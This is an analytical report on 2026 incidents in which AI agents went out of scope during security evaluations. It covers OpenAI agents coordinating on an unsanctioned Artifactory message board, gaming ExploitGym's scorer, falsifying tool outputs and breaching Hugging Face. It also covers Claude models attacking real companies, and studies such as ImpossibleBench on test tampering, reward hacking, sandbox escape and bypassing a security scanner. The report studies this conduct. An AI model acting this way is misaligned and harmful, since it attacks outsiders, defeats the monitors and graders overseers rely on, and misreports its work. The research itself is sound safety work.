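AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and apart from each other. Each OpenAI run had its own container, a closed-off software environment, with no direct internet connection. Agents fetched software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Many agents logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials.

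The agents started their unsanctioned message board in May, during training, using only access that OpenAI had given them. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet needed files from the internet. It tried and failed to get them through Artifactory, but happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent was missing a file for a task about proteins. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own.

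By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by information from the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team observed the message board and some of the forbidden internet use. On 26 June agents exploited a different flaw and made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to a security evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

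The agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level intrusion. It replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the board, and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders had not yet recognised the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a harsher account, in which the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

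The restarted evaluations used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to capture a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, independently investigated what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that on 8 July one agent with an impossible task discovered a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and asked other agents for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

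Within hours, agents on the board had also worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. Under the instructions, an agent had to use only the specified vulnerability and would fail if it got the flag another way. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts and enforce this rule. OpenAI's scorer did not do this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by handing in the flags.

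The agents tried instead to make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate. Some tried to swap the programs they were meant to attack for easier ones, some looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and others worked on altering the record of their own actions. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified tool outputs, apparently as small tests. These agents cheated even though they expected a check, and that expectation led them to put much more effort into hiding the cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

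On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which users had left exposed online. The agent posted them on the board. By 13 July, agents had used exposed credentials and flaws in the company's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and to download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the evaluation ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

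Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to find the answers, as it first seemed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI still described the attack in August as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The second explanation fits better with what the agents already had. They could calculate the flags themselves, and many were convinced that their own tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. But the agents' reasons varied. Greenblatt, who summarised the findings the following day, lists other aims that agents gave in their written reasoning, including getting solutions to particular tasks and access to shared infrastructure or credentials. A forecaster who considered only the most obvious motive,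 stealing the answers, might have thought that keeping the answers off the internet was enough protection.

### Coordination between agents

In about five days, from the first message to the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. They asked questions, shared tools and divided up the work. One agent had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries.

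The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information about the scorer. The agents developed conventions for claiming jobs, vetoing plans and calling a halt. They duplicated work, came into conflict and had to deal with impersonation, but the investigators believe the group reached several goals that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone.

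The advantage of sharing is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a particular way out of its container. If they cannot communicate, 1.2 of them will get out on average. The chance that at least one finds the way out is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200} \approx 0.70,$$

and if the finder tells the others, all 1,200 can use it. The expected number of agents with a way out rises from 1.2 to about 840, although no single agent has become any better at finding flaws. An evaluator who tested the same agents one at a time, each in a fresh environment, would see none of this effect.

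In the actual incident, it mattered a great deal whether an agent reached the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only 1,200 were on the board. But of the 533 agents active on it as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the common effort to cheat, and because of what the investigators describe as a general inclination to help their "peers".

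Training may have encouraged that inclination. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes that they extended this habit to channels nobody had provided. Its researchers reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data an agent should not have shared, had increased sharply. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, each agent that joined changed the others' task as well as their environment.

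### The limits of the inquiry

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, having planned for two. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material they examined was from 7 July or later. They didn't investigate the message boards used in training or how training had produced the behaviour. They also didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which are the questions a forecaster would most like answered.

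The investigators also could not run the main model, an internal research system that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. It accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most or all of the rest. OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident, so the investigators could not test what caused the agents' behavior by, for example, rerunning the model with a solvable task or without a message board.

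The volume of material also complicated the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the board contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators spot-checked the analysis and noticed no deliberate deception, but they say they might have missed it.

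The transcripts also came mainly from a search for agents that had used the board, so they provide little evidence about the tens of thousands that had not, some of which may have found the board and left it alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their findings about what happened on the board are probably reliable in outline, since they could compare messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Their account of motives is less certain because it depends on the agents' written reasoning, which other agents largely selected and summarised.

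### What a designer could have foreseen

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people were conflating different failures. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, AISI had deliberately provided internet access, and earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had reached the internet by accident. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI's technical report, published after he spoke, shows that monitoring did raise alerts in June and early July, but that the responses were inadequate.

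The two July incidents also differ in where the out-of-scope actions came from.

| Source of the gap | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Could a designer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit nobody stated | No instruction against using the internet on outsiders | A smaller part, since the instructions ruled out other ways of getting the flag | Yes, in broad terms |
| A limit stated but not enforced | GitHub's terms of service, which some of the actions violated | The rule to use only the specified vulnerability, which no scorer checked | Yes |
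| A flaw nobody knew of | None needed to reach the internet | Flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's systems | Only that some flaw was likely |
| Permitted steps that add up | Opening accounts, proposing changes and sending messages | Reading and writing in a shared package store | In part |
| People or agents to enlist | Maintainers, coding assistants and later agents | About 1,200 agents on the main board | People, yes; agents, at the latest by June |

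Unenforced limits are the easiest to find in advance, because a designer can go through the written rules and check what would stop an agent from breaking each one. At OpenAI, nothing would have stopped an agent from breaking ExploitGym's rule about the specified vulnerability.

Unstated limits are harder, because nobody can list everything an agent should not do. But a designer who connects a hacking agent to the internet can foresee that it may try to hack something there. AISI had considered this risk with earlier models and accepted it.

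It is less clear how much a written limit would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt it uses in its products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. The experiments changed both at once, so they do not show how much the written limits contributed. The agents on the message board also had a clear written rule, but still worked for days to get around it.

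OpenAI could not have predicted the specific flaws in Artifactory, since even its developer did not know about them. But by early July, OpenAI knew that agents had broken into Artifactory and taken control of it. Such a complicated program was likely to have another flaw, which was reason enough to plan for a second break-in. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment and is rebuilding that environment on the assumption that any single part may fail.

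A designer cannot review every combination of permitted steps, but some kinds are already well known. Security engineers have known for decades that programs meant to be isolated can exchange information through anything that one can write to and another can read. A package store with shared credentials is an obvious place to look for such a channel, at least for someone who expects the agents to have a reason to communicate.

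Before May 2026, few designers would have expected agents to use a message board. OpenAI saw its own agents use one in May and again in June. It first disclosed the break-in a week before AISI's evaluation ended on 28 July, and its researchers described the message board at a security conference about a week after the evaluation ended, so AISI had little chance to learn from the board. But designers could have foreseen without such a precedent that an agent with internet access might try to enlist people, since human attackers have always done so and AISI was deliberately giving its agents the access that a human attacker would have.

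## Why agents take routes outside the task they were given

A large actual action space makes out-of-scope actions possible but doesn't explain why an agent takes them. In AISI's July evaluation, for instance, most agents with open internet access left outsiders alone.

Part of the explanation is specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but misses the purpose. The problem is older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a case that Robert Feldt published in 1998. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves solutions by keeping and varying the ones that score best, was searching for a way to land an aircraft in a simulator. It produced a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format, counted as zero and earned a perfect score.

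Reinforcement learning (RL), which developers use to train today's agents, has the same weakness. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Let $R(\tau)$ be the score of a trajectory $\tau$, and let $U(\tau)$ be how well it serves the developer's purpose. Training raises the average of $R$, but it improves $U$ only as far as the two agree. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model gets a high $R$ by a route with a low $U$.

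An agent working for a customer usually receives no reward, so reward hacking can explain its behavior only if habits from training carry over. Other causes could produce the same behavior.

### Persistence

An agent that gives up at the first obstacle rarely strays far outside its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

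In one internal test, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, the closed-off environment it worked in, was supposed to block access to outside services, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and published its results on GitHub.

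Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step, so they too had apparently meant to take it. They would have looked obedient in a test that recorded only what reached GitHub. The new model differed in how many attempts it was willing to make. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of working, an agent that stops after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 gets through 87% of the time. A restriction that held against every previous model can therefore fail against a more persistent one, even if the new model is no better at any single attempt.

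OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

The GitHub post could have been a misunderstanding, since the agent had two conflicting written instructions. Another case from the same model is harder to excuse. While working on a problem, the agent noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the agent bypassed it and said so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

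OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. It gives no figures, but Anthropic has measured something similar. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during capture-the-flag exercises, through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. The researchers used replay, which means restarting a model many times from a recorded situation to see how often it acts in a given way. They restarted Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

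Without the message, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did. The message was still in the model's context in every case, so forgetting in the ordinary sense cannot explain the drop. The model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction. Each replay also began with a long record of the model already misbehaving, which probably made it more likely to continue than in a fresh run.

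If a few turns can weaken an instruction this much, one given at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end. A short test would not reveal this, because its instructions are always recent.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Evaluators usually have to read a run to tell whether the agent cheated. Zhong and colleagues designed a benchmark whose score alone shows this. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers within a range. For one example, the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent that follows the description will fail the altered tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

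In the "one-off" version of each task, the tests contain one wrong expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they contain both the wrong answer and the right one, so no program can pass without cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. The tasks based on SWE-bench come from real software projects with many files. For these, the team ran the known correct solution against the altered tests and discarded any task in which it still passed, which left 349 tasks. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

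The agents could see and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to prioritize the description, not modify the tests, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate was 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. On the one-off puzzles, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tests' inputs and returned the outputs needed to pass.

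Zhong and colleagues then varied the setup on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a human | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
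| Option to stop and call a human | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Every prompt that Zhong and colleagues compared on the puzzles told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to stop if a test was wrong, and not to write code just to pass that test. That addition nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but made much less difference on the software projects. Perhaps a faulty test is harder to notice in a large project, in which case some of the apparent cheating was confusion. In one run, Opus 4.1 wrote that the behaviour the faulty test demanded would keep older programs working. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

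The option to stop reduced cheating much more in OpenAI's models than in Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, presumably because an agent that has just failed honestly has more reason to try something else. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

All the models in the study date from 2025. Anthropic's September assessment applies the same idea to newer models in simulated environments, using two kinds of task that have no legitimate solution. In the first, an agent doing ordinary software or data work cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. In the second, a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent can reach the flag only by going outside the stated scope.

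| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The newest models are much less likely to try to leave the sandbox, but the models rank quite differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 is best in the first and third worst in the second. The rank correlation between the columns is exactly zero, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With eight models this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that each model has a general level of rule-breaking that one test can measure.

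The percentages probably overstate the danger, because in these tests another AI builds the situation as it goes along and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often agents meet impossible tasks in ordinary work.

### How training can reward rule-breaking

Impossible tasks also turn up in training by accident, and there they can do lasting damage. Suppose that a share $c$ of a model's attempts at some training task are cheating attempts. Honest attempts earn the reward with probability $h$. Cheating attempts always meet the grader's test but earn the reward only when the grader misses the cheating, which happens with probability $m$. In a simple model of RL, one round of training changes $c$ to $c'$ according to

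$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \eta\,(m-h),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. On an easy task $h$ is close to 1, so cheating gains nothing and usually dies out. On an impossible task $h$ is 0, and cheating spreads whenever the grader sometimes misses it. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a grader that never notices, cheating grows from one attempt in 1,000 to half of all attempts in about 69 rounds. If the grader also rewards an agent for reporting that the task cannot be done, $h$ rises towards 1 and the pressure reverses.

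The formula covers only one task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave evidence that a model that learns to cheat at one task can become more willing to break rules elsewhere. The team taught a model about reward-hacking methods, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to hack those tasks, as expected, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the research project's code.

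Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from reward hacking itself than from repeatedly doing something the model took to be forbidden.

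MacDiarmid's team deliberately supplied the knowledge of hacking, which left open whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments. Models had reward-hacked some of these during actual training runs, and reviewers had found the others to be hackable.

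In simulations of the summer's security incidents, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and external systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the model before this training nor the publicly available models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or no forbidden route to a high score, so many ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

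Anthropic's September assessment reports results for one of these simulations, a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The task cannot be done honestly, and the instructions say that using an unrelated vulnerability does not count. A model deliberately trained to reward-hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did.

The contrast is large, but the experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action. It is uncertain how common such environments are in real training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic thinks such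 flaws contributed to its incidents but were not the only cause.

Anthropic also had some training environments that contained a real obstacle and rewarded the agent only if it accepted failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake.

Reward hacking may also teach a model to think about its grader. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms beliefs about its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. Versions of several leading models saved partway through training reason about graders this way without special prompting. The agents on OpenAI's message board fit this description well, because they worked for days to satisfy a scorer that was not checking them.

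### Knowing violations in METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR published the report in May 2026 after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared their most capable internal models and much confidential information.

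METR grades each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception covers the steps it took to hide this, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

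These counts can't be turned into rates. METR chose 18 of the cases because they looked interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, and that number probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. The catalogue also includes only deliberate violations, so it cannot show how many out-of-scope actions are mistakes. It does establish that agents knowingly commit violations, often with some concealment, outside tests designed to provoke them.

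*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports how often models tried to cheat in AISI's security exercises. Every model examined tried to cheat in some runs, and the rates showed no clear relation to capability. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that stronger models generally cheated more. AISI infers that a model's cheating depends substantially on how its developer trained it, including the alignment training, and not only on its capability. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

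When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often as allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning does not settle whether they did, since The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases. In other cases, models' reasoning included the question of whether an action would count as cheating, and they took the action anyway.

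Cheating can also distort forecasts of success. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly available model it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's 50% time horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR considers neither figure reliable.

### Comparing three explanations

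An agent might go outside its task because it pursues the stated goal too literally, because training has taught it to break rules, or because it misunderstands what it is allowed to do. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the agent will behave if the setup changes.

| Explanation | If the task becomes solvable | If someone states the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Over-literal pursuit of the goal | Mostly stops, because the intended route now works | Mostly stops, because the limits are now part of the task |
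| Learned rule-breaking | Falls, but continues where cheating is easier than the work | Continues, perhaps with more effort to hide it |
| Plain error | Continues, unless the obstacle caused the confusion | Stops, if the statement corrects the mistake and the agent takes notice |

Ideally, researchers would take an agent that had gone out of scope, fix its task and run it again with nothing else changed. Most published experiments instead give the agent a permitted way to stop.

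An internal Anthropic research model was attacking its assigned target as intended when that machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then looked for the target elsewhere and broke into an outside company's system. In replays, Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. With that instruction, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was down. In another of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so failed. It tried seven more times during the run and also broke into someone else's machine.

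GPT-5 and o3 responded similarly when ImpossibleBench gave them the option to stop. Agents that accept the first chance to quit do not appear to have a settled preference for breaking rules. These two behaved more like agents that treated finishing as required, as expected if they were pursuing the task too literally.

But repairing the task would not prevent every violation. Zhong and colleagues read some of the runs that a monitor had flagged as cheating on ordinary, solvable programming tasks, and most were real cases. The misworded prompts at AISI also explain only some of its out-of-scope runs. Difficulty may matter as well as impossibility. Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's report on his podcast, quotes a finding that Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. In ImpossibleBench, however, models cheated more on the altered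 versions of easier tasks, possibly because a cheat that works in a complicated project is itself hard to write.

Plain error fits the third incident best. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into the systems of a fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway. In replays from this part of the run, it acted against the real company's site about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material, without altering or attacking anything. A direct note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

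When asked who had authorised the attack, the model answered every time that nobody had. Without such a question, it mentioned permission in only 1.5% of replays. Its mistake was therefore careless, but it responded to correction, which a model with a firm habit of breaking rules would not have done.

The best evidence for learned rule-breaking is the simulated Hugging Face attack. Only the deliberately trained model attacked, although the production models faced the same impossible task with the same stated limit, so neither the task nor its wording can explain the difference. The 25 cases in METR's catalogue that combine overreach with deception also count against innocent misunderstanding, since an agent that believes it has permission has less reason to hide what it is doing.

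No single explanation covers all the incidents, and the mix of causes seems to vary between models. Solvable tasks, clear limits and a way to stop would probably prevent a large share of out-of-scope actions. If an evaluator provides all three and still sees violations, there is good reason to suspect the model's training. Mythos 5 is hard to classify this way, because a reminder of the limits usually stopped it at once but lost much of its effect within a few turns.

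Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it, and to state what is in scope in every prompt. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". In all four of its incidents, the prompt contained such a claim, which became false when the misconfiguration opened the connection, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

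## What an agent believes about whether its surroundings are real

Predicting what an agent will do requires predicting whether it will believe its surroundings are real. An agent that would never knowingly harm anyone may still cause harm if it mistakes real people for part of an exercise. For example, publishing a malicious software package on a mock registry harms nobody and may be the right move in a security exercise, but the same command on a real registry attacks everyone who installs the package.

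| | The agent thinks they are real | The agent thinks they are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **The surroundings are real** | Correct: ordinary use | Mistaken: the agent may harm people it takes for inventions |
| **The surroundings are simulated** | Mistaken: nobody is harmed, and the test shows how the agent treats people it takes to be real | Correct: nobody is harmed, but the agent may behave differently elsewhere |

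Evaluators usually want the bottom-left box, so a good test of this kind depends on the agent being wrong.

The table leaves out some beliefs that mattered in 2026. An agent can think that a company is real but has agreed to be attacked, or that the computers are real but the people are bots. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation can also take this to mean that nobody can get hurt, which gives it less reason to hold back, or that someone is grading its conduct, which may give it more reason to.

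### Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own capture-the-flag tests and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into an outside organisation's systems. Four of those six runs affected the same company.

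All six runs used challenges built by Irregular, a firm that supplies Anthropic with security tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't show how often a model attacks outsiders when it can, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs found the connection.

The run that worries Anthropic most came from Mythos 5 and lasted nearly 1,900 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. It had read in a document that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It spent more than 1,000 actions trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside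 systems installed the package, all of them probably run by security firms that check new uploads. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

At first, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's defences against bots looked like those of the real internet, and correctly concluded that publishing the package there would be a real attack and unacceptable. By its next action it had decided that its surroundings weren't real, because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the sites' security certificates and the clocks showed 2026. A model's training data ends some time before people use it, so the correct date can look like a date in the future. After that, the model treated nearly every sign of reality as part of a convincing simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted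 parts of it.

The internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was more careful at first. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. The certificates were genuine, but some replies were implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet and that nearby machines were other contestants' targets. It then broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised the company's name.

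Opus 4.7 knew in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real. It downloaded users' records and, in one run, deleted a user's account. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It favoured the explanation that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic staff found a batch of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. One of them contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up. It had made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. On the machine it broke into, it read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*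 reports that this model never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps, and considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with it in only 1%.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

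| Model | What its reasoning said about the targets | How it responded to signs that they were real | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Hardly considered the question | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Accepted them and carried on | It lost access to the target |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Explained them away | The session timed out as it prepared another malicious package |
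| Internal research model | Simulated, until late in the run | Investigated, then drew the wrong conclusion | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |

Only the internal model's attack ended because the model decided to end it.

### What changed in Anthropic's account

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.) It argued that the prompts had misled the models into believing, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

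On 9 September, Anthropic named two alignment problems in the same incidents. They were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Apart from the fourth incident, the known events had barely changed, but Anthropic had revised its view of what the models believed. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

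The main evidence for bias comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each step without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only three actions, about 1% of the total. For the internal model's long deliberation, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that should make. After independent pieces of evidence $e_1, \dots, e_k$, the odds that the surroundings are real are

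$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}{P(\text{sim} \mid e_1,\dots,e_k)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{real})}{P(e_i \mid \text{sim})}.$$

Suppose the prompt leaves an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and that each sign of reality is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the probability that its surroundings are real from 1% to 9%, two raise it to 50%, and three to 91%. Given its prompt, Mythos 5 could reasonably dismiss the first sign or two, but probably not hundreds. The internal model's theory was harder to refute, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce every sign that the real one does. But such a replica would be so hard to build that the theory deserved a very low probability from the start.

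Mythos 5's answers also shifted in ways that the evidence doesn't explain. Just after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. This dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package. Later, when the harness condensed the record of the run, the figure rose to about 40%. The model was also twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question was described as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

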